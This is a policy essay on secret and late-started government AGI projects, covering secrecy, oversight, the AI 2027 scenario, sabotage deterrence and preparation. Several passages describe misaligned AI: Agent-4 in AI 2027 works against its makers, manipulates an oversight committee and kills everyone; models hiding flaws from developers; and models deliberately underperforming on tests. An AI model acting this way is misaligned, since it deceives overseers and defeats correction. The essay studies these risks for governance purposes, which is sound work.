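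The US government did something like this in 2026. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without specific authority to block it or a set threshold for doing so. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." A week after the order that took Fable offline, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that the public still didn't know whether officials had acted out of concern for national security, dislike of Anthropic, or both. Neither was a secret project, but both suggest that officials in a hurry act before explaining why, and may never explain.

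Secrecy also becomes more valuable with time. Early on, a project has little worth hiding, and a rival that learns of it has years to respond. A leak does much more damage later, when a few months' lead may decide a great deal. The physicist Leo Szilard begged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret while most of them still thought a bomb was a remote possibility. According to Situational Awareness, they mocked and ignored him. The government only took the matter seriously once most scientists agreed with him.

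Finally, a late project can be physically small, which makes it easier to hide. An early one has to get money from Congress, buy land and recruit staff, all of which attract attention. By the time AI does most of the research, the decisive models will already be running in a few company data centers, and officials could take charge by amending a contract and giving a few hundred people security clearances. The public may know little about those models. When the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 26, 2026* (2026) relayed an observer's point that this would slow the release of models but not their training. So a measure meant to protect the public can also widen the gap between the models the public has seen and those that exist.

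Operation Warp Speed started late but was very public, because everyone already knew about the virus and the vaccine trials needed tens of thousands of volunteers. A late AI project would need no volunteers, which makes it easier to hide.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument against this kind of secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

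He guessed that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they tell the public. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, even while they use the system to build better ones, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors, and being shut down. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly to avoid being shut down. As research speeds up, a delay of the same length also hides more progress.

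During that time, he thinks, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Some decisions he lists are technical, such as whether to retrain a model so that people can follow its reasoning, if this would take months and make it weaker. Others are about power, such as whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagree.

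Kokotajlo argues that leaving these decisions to a small group is unusually dangerous because some flaws in an AI system lead it to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Engineers eventually find and fix ordinary flaws. But if developers have already given access and responsibility to a system that is more capable than they are and hides its flaws, a single mistake could be catastrophic. He compares this with SpaceX, which simulates its rockets using well-tested laws of physics and still sees them blow up, then fixes the simulation and tries again. AI developers have no such laws to predict what goals a model will end up with, and they may not get a second try.

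Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, but they could calculate the risk. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Project members would have to argue about whether it was safe, and those who had already approved risky steps would want to believe that the steps were safe.

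Kokotajlo thinks government involvement could make this problem worse. If a company hides its progress from the president and an employee reports it, the White House may become alarmed and shut the project down. But if the company has already told the president that it needs his help to keep dangerous technology away from China, he is likely to see the same employee as a traitor and could help discredit the report. He would lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence himself, and he would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. So even a company with bad intentions would have good reason to involve the government early. If Kokotajlo is right, a secret government-led project can have fewer effective checks than a secret private one.

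He proposes letting many more people examine the models without giving them the weights. Once a company's AI passed certain tests, the company would publish the scores of its best internal systems, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, and publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it believes the public is not in danger. Employees could criticize that document publicly without asking permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the evidence, although the same small group would still make the decisions.

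That figure probably overstates the benefit, since thousands of researchers with the same access would find many of the same problems, and the serious experiments need chips that most of them don't have. Every new account is also another way to extract information from the model. But a much smaller program might be enough, since METR's small team at Anthropic caught the understatement in the company's public risk report. Having some reviewers who don't answer to the people who want the project to continue seems to matter most. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his argument, and is less confident in any particular set of policies.

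### A worked scenario: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how such a project might come about. The events in a scenario are not evidence of what will happen in reality. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they warn that the later part is much less grounded than the part up to 2026. They describe the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and hope it doesn't come true. It is useful here because it specifies who knows what at each point, which most arguments about secret projects leave vague.

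*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In late 2026, the Pentagon starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber and research work, under a contract with the same high-priority "DX" rating that the congressional commission had requested for its AGI program. The table lists the story's events in 2027.

| Month in 2027 | What has happened | Who knows | What the US government does |
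|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and several Chinese spies | Continues its contract |
| February | China steals Agent-2's weights | Senior officials | Discusses nationalization, decides against it, and sends in security staff |
| May | Agent-3 has automated coding | The president and his advisers, but not the British government | Requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models |
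| August | AI systems dominate AI research | Close allies get a limited look | Plans to seize rival companies' data centers if the lead is in danger |
| October | Agent-4 appears to be working against its makers | Everyone, after a leak to the *New York Times* | Joins a committee that runs the company |

The government takes control through a contract, then security staff, then clearances, and finally seats on a management committee, but the president never announces a project. Each step is a reasonable response to the latest alarm, and the public first learns what the government has been involved in from the leak.

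The secrecy also fails to keep out Chinese spies, who are inside the project from the start, while Congress and most allies know very little. Of the 200 OpenBrain employees in the secret group, only 10 work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and another 15 belong to teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities. When the security clearances arrive, the company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might talk, so a measure designed to stop spies removes some of the project's best critics.

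Congress sends subpoenas after the leak, but by then China is only two months behind and OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for research and cybersecurity. Researchers ask the new committee to stop using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and manipulates the committee. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), this ending concludes with the AI killing everyone with a bioweapon.

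In the story, officials also prepare in August to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the companies that are behind and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent. According to the story, resistance from the companies' chief executives would be a legal and political nightmare, but the government might win them over by giving them a place in the project. In the other ending, according to TBPN Digest, the government does centralize compute. Outside researchers join OpenBrain, which returns to designs whose reasoning people can read. They catch the problem in time and build a superintelligence that behaves as intended.

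But it is supposed to serve a committee of company leaders and government officials. Although everyone survives in this ending, a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world.

Some of the AI 2027 scenario already looks dated. It gave OpenBrain a clear lead over its American rivals, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were close together at the start of 2026. Three companies with similar models are harder to hide than one, and each has a motive to expose the others. The real companies have also told outsiders more than OpenBrain does. Anthropic gave METR access, and the public learned within months that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team doesn't expect full nationalization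 but does expect intense pressure on governments to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare.

### Who could refuse an order?

Most abuses of power need many people's help. A leader who wants to spy on opponents or rig an election depends on engineers, clerks and police officers, any of whom might refuse, work slowly or call a journalist. If AI systems replace the researchers in a government project, the government no longer has to worry that they will resign, but the public loses people who might have protected it. The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch made this point in the June 2026 exchange where others discussed automation as a solution to the staffing problem.

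Amodei has made a similar argument about whole countries. In an essay that the technology newsletter Platformer quotes, he writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and those people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Autocracies that rely on AI would not have those limits.

Automation could remove much of the protection that comes from the risk that someone will report an illegal plan. Suppose a plan requires 200 people to know about it, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 87 percent. If automation cuts the number of people to 10, the chance falls to about 10 percent. In practice, their decisions wouldn't be independent, because people watch what happens to the first person who speaks up. Each person would also be less likely to report the plan if the project had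 already fired its doubters.

Employees' objections are far from a perfect check today. Obsolete's *AI Worker Power Is Near Its Peak* says that Google let its Pentagon contract, Project Maven, lapse in 2019 after employees objected, and that Palantir took the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. According to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter in April 2026 asking the company to refuse classified military work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power". The deals went ahead anyway, so open protest seems to be losing its force even though companies still need their researchers.

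Leaks may be a stronger protection than protests, because one person can leak without persuading anyone else. But a covert project works hardest to prevent leaks. In *AI 2027*, the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy that way. The same wiretaps would presumably make it riskier for an honest employee to speak to a reporter.

In principle, a developer could train an AI system to refuse illegal orders in people's place, or even to report them. But the people who run the project decide how to train the model, and they could secretly remove this behavior. It would also be an odd safety measure, because a model that defies its operators for good reasons can look much like a dangerous one. To judge the model's behavior, an outsider would need to know what the developers had trained it to do, which is another reason to give outsiders access to the project.

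Even after AI automated a project's research, the project would for a while still need people outside the laboratory, such as soldiers and power station staff. How long this protects anyone depends on how quickly AI can do those jobs too, or persuade the people who hold them.

### Could the project become a world government?

Kokotajlo worries that even if the AI works perfectly, the project's leaders could use it to take over the US government, and later the world. He also describes a less dramatic route that seems more plausible. The leaders might intend to share their power but fear that they would then stand trial for reckless decisions they made during the project. If they asked their AI how to avoid a trial, its very good advice could help them keep power.

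In its note on world government, Forethought explains how any project could reach that position. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows when its written principles are unclear or need to change, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board then controls systems that might automate almost the whole economy, build an army or disarm other countries without bloodshed. The board could still share control, for example by giving other governments the weights, but nobody could force it to.

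This argument assumes a fast, sustained intelligence explosion that needs little help from outside the project. If progress stalls, or the project still depends on foreign factories for its chips, other countries keep their bargaining power. The argument is therefore much weaker if the window lasts ten years than if it lasts six months, but late projects are most likely to begin when the window is short.

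Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more physical force and can step in, while nothing similar stands above a government. It still favors a government-led project, because it thinks democratic governments have more experience than companies at controlling political power, and more right to it. It would prefer that several democracies run the project together, under an agreement that expires. It expects that if a company gets to AGI first, the company's government will take over anyway, with a project "set up in haste and without multilateral involvement".

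A secret project started late would have the government's physical force behind it but few of the democratic checks that are supposed to make governments safer. A legislature can't question officials about a program it hasn't heard of, and voters can't remove anyone over it. This reasoning is tentative and leaves out many other considerations. But anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to get a government project started early, while there is still time to negotiate who controls it.

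### Sabotage as a deterrent

Other countries would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this fear. China would be in danger if an American project lost control of a superintelligence, and would face a weapon it couldn't match if the project kept control. Chinese leaders would therefore be safer if the project never finished, and the same would apply to American leaders and a Chinese project.

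Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each side knows that the other will sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, so neither attempts it. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
2. They secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often.
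3. Hackers openly attack data centers or their power supply.
4. The military bombs the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

According to the paper, bombing is probably unnecessary because AI training is unpredictable enough to disguise many quieter attacks, and protecting a large project is impractical. No defense can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting an above-ground data center, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars.

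They use this theory to argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They imagine a desert compound full of chips and researchers, which satellites would easily spot, and they think China would act before the project was finished. They expect this would typically lead to extreme escalation. They would prefer that both countries accept the standoff, use AI to strengthen their economies, and keep it away from terrorists.

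### Would a rival find a late project in time?

Unlike that desert compound, a late covert project could run in existing commercial data centers, using staff who already worked in them. Satellite photographs would then show nothing new, so China might well miss the project if it relied on them.

China probably wouldn't rely on satellite photographs to discover a late project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If the Gladstone researchers are right about how deeply China has penetrated American laboratories, its spies would be in place before any project began. A late project therefore seems fairly likely to stay hidden from satellites and the American public, but not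 from Beijing.

The more serious problem is that Beijing may find out too late to respond carefully. Suppose it needs 4 months to confirm its spies' reports, consult its experts and decide on a response. If the project starts 24 months before superintelligence and Beijing discovers it after 6, it has 18 months left. If the project starts 6 months before and Beijing discovers it after 3, it has only 3 months left, which is less than it needs, and must act before it knows what it is dealing with. It would also wonder why the Americans hid the project, and the most obvious explanation would be that they wanted to win before anyone could stop them.

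This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a threat only deters a government that believes it will be caught in time. The threat of sabotage also gives a government an incentive to hide its project and start as late as it can. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the same threat to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day check a data center and report only whether it was training a dangerous model, without revealing any secrets, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Inspection could work for governments that expect it to make them safer, but it would do little to stop one that thinks it is three months from winning.

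Another objection is that the theory has no clear trigger. A nuclear launch is a single event that radar can detect, whereas AI research speeds up gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes research that AI assists from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all of it, but a foreign spy might struggle to tell them apart. The paper proposes that governments agree beforehand on which activities would provoke which responses, so that neither side mistakes a small attack for the start of a war. Two governments could probably agree on some of this, such as a ban on fortified data centers. They would find it harder to agree on how much automation is too much while both were racing to automate.

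Sabotage might also fail. In *AI 2027*, the United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, but China has already moved much of its compute to an isolated site, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. An attacker whose low-level sabotage fails must then give up or escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't deny that the standoff is dangerous, but they defend it mainly as better than the alternatives. They argue that states would break a voluntary moratorium without a way to verify it, and that a bid for monopoly would provoke an attack. They also see the standoff as a temporary period in which governments have a reason to develop the inspections they currently lack.

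Location is another problem, particularly for late projects. The paper recommends building large AI data centers far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A project that moves into existing buildings has to accept their locations. And if China knew that the United States had hidden a superintelligence project among ordinary commercial data centers, it would have reason to suspect all of them.

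### What is worth hiding?

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A state shouldn't let terrorists or hostile governments copy a model that can design weapons, and a public announcement might push other countries into a race. Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would lead to an intense race that the most reckless competitor would win. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could with or without an announcement.

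That belief is the weakest part of his argument. If Chan, the Brookings scholar, is right that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, they are not yet racing as hard as they can, and announcing an American national project could change their minds. Secrecy would then be useful if it worked, but Chinese leaders who discovered a hidden project would probably find it more alarming than an announced one. So the argument for hiding a project's existence is strong only if China would not otherwise race harder and its spies would fail to notice the project, which is possible but would be rash to count on.

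A project could hide several different things, and the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy differ a lot depending on what is hidden. Much of the confusion comes from treating secrecy as all or nothing. Kokotajlo says he once thought about openness too simplistically, with published weights at one extreme and total secrecy at the other.

| What the project hides | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
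| Model weights | Thieves and terrorists can't run the model | Little, if outside researchers can test it under supervision |
| Training methods | Rivals take longer to catch up | Outsiders can't repeat the work to check it |
| Test results | Rivals don't know how far ahead it is | Officials and voters don't know how far AI has progressed |
| The safety case | Very little | Outside experts can't find the mistakes |
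| Its existence | Surprise, and less public opposition | Oversight, public consent, and the trust of other countries |

The case for hiding the weights is very strong, and Kokotajlo agrees with it. The case for hiding training methods is nearly as strong, although methods are harder to protect because people can memorize them. He thinks publishing the safety case and internal capabilities would mostly tell China things it already knew or things that wouldn't help it race. This is more convincing for the safety case than for test results. A rival can learn from a score that some approach works, and that alone may save it months of trying others.

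Hiding the project's existence would also make it harder to slow down. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 468* that any hope of slowing or pausing powerful AI depends on companies sharing information about their progress and on tools for verifying that information, much as nuclear arms control did. If the American project found a dangerous flaw in its AI and needed six months to fix it, the US government would have to admit that the project existed before it could agree on a pause with China, and then persuade the Chinese government to believe its other claims about the project.

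## Can governments prepare now and decide later?

A government can do much of the slow work for a frontier AI project before it decides whether to start one. It can pass laws, place inspectors in the laboratories, get staff security clearances and build secure sites, then wait for better evidence. Most of this costs far less than a project and would save months later. But preparing early only helps if officials learn in time that they need to decide, and at the end of 2026 they had no reliable way to learn that.

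### Preparation as an option

Preparing for a government AI project is like buying a financial option, which gives its buyer the right to buy something later at an agreed price. The buyer pays a small premium today and loses only that premium if she never uses the right. A government that prepares spends money and political effort now, and in return it can set up the project faster if it goes ahead.

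Suppose an unprepared government needs six months to decide and nine months to take over and reorganize a company. Suppose also that preparation cuts the takeover and reorganization to three months, and that rules agreed in advance cut the decision to one. The table shows how much time the project, once set up, would have to work before superintelligence.

| | Six-month window | Two-year window | Ten-year window |
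|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 9 months too late | 9 months left | 105 months left |
| Faster set-up | 3 months too late | 15 months left | 111 months left |
| Faster set-up and faster decision | 2 months left | 20 months left | 116 months left |

Preparation hardly matters if the window lasts ten years. If it lasts two, preparation more than doubles the working time, and nearly half of the gain comes from deciding faster. If it lasts six months, only a government that has prepared both the decision and the buildings has any working time. Preparing to decide faster also costs less, because it takes rules and information rather than buildings.

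Some preparations cost far more than others. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year. A secure data center of the kind Gladstone's researchers wanted would take years and cost billions. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in five chance that it will want a project, and preparation costs $2 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the time it saves would be worth more than $10 billion to a government that went ahead with the project.

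Preparing now differs from buying a financial option in three ways. The price isn't fixed, so the companies may cost far more by the time the government wants them. Nobody knows when the option will expire. Preparations also go out of date as staff with security clearances change jobs, chips age, and plans written around one model stop fitting the next, so the government has to keep paying to renew them.

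Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US while the government waits to decide. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that the president could use export controls and an emergency economic law to stop a company from moving its money, equipment and model weights abroad. The president can use both powers without a vote in Congress, which nationalization requires. The government therefore has little reason to seize a company early just to keep it in the country.

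### Taking control in steps

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the AI research group Convergence Analysis predicts that the US government will move in this direction without any grand plan. It expects officials to respond to each new security worry with another measure of control, and to buy the laboratories outright only as a last resort. The group says it is describing this path, not recommending it. It lists thirteen kinds of control, each ranging from light to heavy.

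| What the government controls | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on use and accidents | Officials permanently inside the laboratory |
| Management | Government advisers | Government picks the executives |
| Joint work | Single contracts | Laboratories merge into a federal agency |
| Development | Companies report large training runs | Ban on large training runs |
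| Customers | Companies name their main customers | State is the only distributor |
| Uses | Companies report uses and misuse | State decides every use |
| Compute | Companies report their chips | State owns the main data centers |
| Staff | Security clearances | State employment, at the extreme by conscription |
| Research | Some findings become classified | State owns the intellectual property |
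| Cybersecurity | Companies report break-ins | Government teams test the defenses |
| Containment | Isolated testing | Federal switch to shut a model down |
| Shares | Stake of 10 to 25 percent | Full buyout |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | Cap on investors' returns |

Many of these measures have precedents. Federal inspectors work permanently at nuclear plants, and the government took majority ownership of General Motors in 2009. The researchers think a combination of them would meet the government's security needs with much less legal and political difficulty than ownership. Even in the most drastic of their three hypothetical scenarios, set in 2035, the company the government buys is a biotech startup whose AI has made terrible bioweapons easy to design.

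Events in 2026 fit the prediction fairly well, since the government put more and more pressure on the companies without taking over a laboratory.

A reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. One of the researchers replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that politicians would be unlikely to go from ordinary regulation to nationalization within a couple of months. He expected government involvement to grow over two to five years. He may be right about the politics, but that pace would make it risky to rely on gradual steps as preparation, because a two-year window would close at about the time the fastest version of this process finished.

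Some steps also leave the final decision more open than others. Reports on chips, inspectors in the laboratories and better security are useful whether the government later wants a project, a halt or neither, while board seats and state-owned intellectual property are mainly useful if it intends to run AI development itself. So a government that wants to decide later should take the first kind of step early, and perhaps avoid the word "nationalization". Another reader pointed out that people who would accept some monitoring may reject it under that name, and one of the researchers agreed that the word fits the lighter measures badly.

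### Safety rules for a project that doesn't exist yet

A government can work out how a project should run even if it doesn't want one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development under its control, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She announces four priorities but lists only three: the project should keep assessing how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI systems behave as intended, stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI.

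She describes seven safety features. She says outright that research on testing models can begin before a project does, and that planning for the end should ideally start long before. The rest of the division in this table is inferred from what each feature requires.

| Feature | What can exist before launch | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Emergency channels, legal protection for whistleblowers | Reports on the project's models |
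| Rules for pausing | Tests for extreme dangers, provisional limits | Judging whether a model has crossed a limit |
| Board of technical experts | A law that gives it binding authority | Votes on training and deployment |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Methods and trained auditors | Risk estimates for each model |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking of rivals, plans for crises | Talks about the project's own progress |
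| Verification research | Tools for checking treaties, perhaps built into chips | Inspections under a treaty |
| Plan for automated research | Limits on what AI systems may do alone | Supervision of their work |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel for dangerous AI capabilities, with regular drills. A useful precedent is CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

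She also wants junior technical staff to be able to halt a training run, just as any Toyota production-line worker can stop the line. More senior people would have to approve longer halts. Staff would call a designated contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Before each new stage, the technical team would have to convince the board that it was safe to continue.

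The board needs an act of Congress, so it is probably the slowest item and the one most worth starting early. Without that law, a project started late would have only the outside checks the president chose to accept.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to prove very advanced models safe before companies can train them, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Early research can't remove that problem, but it might reveal it before the government commits itself. The research would then be useful even if it led the government to decide against the project.

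### A treaty written in advance

William MacAskill has drafted a treaty for a coalition project in plain English. Forethought published it so that a draft would be ready if some event suddenly made political leaders want an international project. MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that built the first global satellite communications network.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it might keep China from joining later. The United States would get 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for all countries that keep its basic rules, and other countries and companies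 could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, about twice the number used to train Grok 4. They would also have to accept oversight to confirm that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, with several governments as the customer.

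Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, but the treaty text doesn't include this rule. Companies may own shares but can't vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone. With the founders' rule, it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

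The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains where this idea comes from. Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent, though it needed some European support for important decisions. Its partners accepted these terms quickly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and took management of the system away from an American company.

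Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States did give up its majority, but it is less encouraging about speed. Even the quick interim deal came about two years after Congress passed the law behind Intelsat in August 1962. A text drafted in advance could save some of that time, but governments would still have to bargain over it.

A promise to renegotiate may also be worth much less once one member has superintelligence on its territory. To address this, MacAskill proposes putting half the data centers outside the United States, giving every founder's leaders a switch that shuts the data centers down, and splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders. Governments can copy a treaty text in a day, but these protections would take longer to install. Nobody seems to be keeping the text up to date, either. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026)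 describes most of this work as unfinished research that the organization doesn't plan to continue.

### An off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, it will probably cause human extinction. Its governance researchers therefore want states to prepare to stop AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they call for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. They expect the world to need such a halt eventually, and think it may have to last decades.

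They compare this with three other futures: a US national project that races for global dominance, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They rate the national project as high-risk for loss of control, war, and a lasting bad outcome such as a permanent dictatorship. It does well only on misuse, because fewer people would have access to powerful models. They rate the Off Switch followed by a halt as low-risk on everything except a lasting bad outcome, which they rate as medium.

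These ratings are judgments, and they depend heavily on the belief that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. But part of the case doesn't depend on that belief, because a national project could fail in many ways. It would have to keep its lead, keep terrorists away from its models, avoid a war, get past any technical limits, control its AI, turn its advantage into lasting security, and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of going well, all seven would go well only 48 percent of the time. The real chances are unknown and not independent.

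An off switch would, up to a point, make a later government project easier. To stop large training runs, a government has to know where the chips are, who is using them and what the models can do, and it would need the same information to take charge. It could also use a halt to finish setting up a project while the companies were paused, provided that rival countries had stopped too.

The off switch leaves both choices open until someone uses it, but an international halt would restrict a government once it signed. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), companies would have to report runs above a lower threshold to the agreement's technical body, which could pause them, and both American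 and Chinese inspectors would have to approve. A government that signed could not run a frontier project without breaking the agreement or persuading the others to change it.

### Should states announce their limits early?

Some advocates of international control think states should agree on cooperation, and announce what would make them retaliate, well before AI automates most research. One reason is that even successful diplomacy is slow. France proposed a common authority over European coal and steel in May 1950. Six countries signed the treaty 11 months later, and it took effect in July 1952, 26 months after the proposal. That was fast for a treaty, but too slow for a two-year window.

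Another reason is that equal limits are easier to negotiate while nobody knows who will win the race. Every country might still lose, so each has some reason to accept them. A country that is clearly ahead would accept only terms that kept it ahead.

If no agreement exists, a threatened state could announce which activities it would consider dangerous, such as automating AI research outside any shared framework. It could also say how it would respond, from trade restrictions and cyberattacks up to strikes on data centers as a last resort. Advocates would keep the limits somewhat vague so that rivals stay cautious and the state isn't forced to act. An early announcement gives other governments time to argue and negotiate. If the state waits, a rival may cross a limit before learning that it exists.

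This reasoning is sound about time but less convincing about threats. A vague limit can cause the misunderstanding it is meant to prevent, and foreign threats may make voters more eager for a national project. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so a strict limit might have required a response on the day a government announced it. A government that doubts an intelligence explosion will ever happen can also easily agree to generous terms, because it never expects to have to honor them.

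Early agreement also conflicts with quiet preparation for a national project. The United States can't easily persuade China that AGI should be a shared effort while it builds a secure site for its own. It would have to disclose the preparations, perhaps by offering to let inspectors in.

### What would start a project?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that each government's decision will depend on how it perceives the risks and on sudden advances in AI. A trigger replaces some of the guesswork with a rule officials agreed on beforehand. It needs a measurement, someone to report it and a deadline for the decision.

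Training compute is the easiest to measure because the largest runs need thousands of expensive chips. But better algorithms let companies reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute limit soon becomes too high. Anthropic tracks the share of research done by AI, but that doesn't measure how fast research is advancing. The pace of progress is closest to what a government needs to know, but it is very hard to measure.

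Suppose Congress had decided in early 2026 that a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress at any company would force a vote on a project. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no such doubling. In November, METR's main measure was 1.9, with a wide margin of error. Read strictly, the rule would not have forced a vote, although progress at Anthropic had been unusually fast for about a year. A threshold of 1.5 could have forced one in September based on the company's own figures, but it would also be more likely to force a vote by mistake.

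The government could set several thresholds, each triggering a stronger response than the last. For example, it might require monthly reports to Congress at a 1.3-fold speedup, bring in more inspectors and start contract talks at 1.5, and require a vote within 30 days at 2. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar approach inside a project, where staff would have to report a capability at a level well below the one at which they must stop.

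A company shouldn't be the only one to take the measurement. It may report too low a figure to avoid a takeover, or too high a figure to impress investors. Anthropic's public risk report understated its acceleration, and METR could publish only part of its own evidence. Outside evaluators could take the measurement if the law let them send the full results to officials. Employees also need a protected way to report, because they may notice a change first. Evaluators can't rely on test scores alone, because some models can deliberately do badly on tests.

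Under MacAskill's proposed one-month pause, a panel of experts would make the final judgment, using technical measures only as a guide. A panel is harder to game than a technical measure, but it takes time, and whoever appoints its members strongly influences its judgment.

An accurate signal can also come too late. If evaluators start with data that is three months old and take eleven weeks, as METR did, nearly six months pass before anyone debates the result. Permanent evaluators inside the companies could avoid most of that delay. So could a rule that officials must decide on incomplete evidence, though they would then make more mistakes, so a trigger should force a decision rather than start the project automatically. Otherwise a flawed test, or someone who wanted the project and knew how to produce the right score, could start a national AI program.

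### Objections to preparing

Preparations meant to guard against China might lead it to speed up its own AI work. Chinese officials who saw the United States giving researchers security clearances and building a fortified data center could reasonably conclude that it had already decided to start a project. The best way to reduce this risk is to start with preparations that don't help anyone race, such as testing methods, whistleblower laws and tools for checking treaties, and to do them openly. This doesn't work for the secure data center, which is the slowest preparation and one of the most provocative, because Chinese officials couldn't tell from satellite images whether the government wanted to build superintelligence there or only protect existing models.

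A prepared government may also start a project that it should not have started. Once it has the staff, the buildings and the legal authority, officials will find reasons to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprepared government has a 10 percent chance of starting a project, and that such a project has a 20 percent chance of going well. Preparation raises these figures to 25 and 60 percent. The overall chance of a good project rises from 2 to 15 percent, but the chance of a bad one also rises, from 8 to 10 percent. People who think a bad project would be catastrophic might therefore oppose preparing, even though it makes any given project much more likely to go well.

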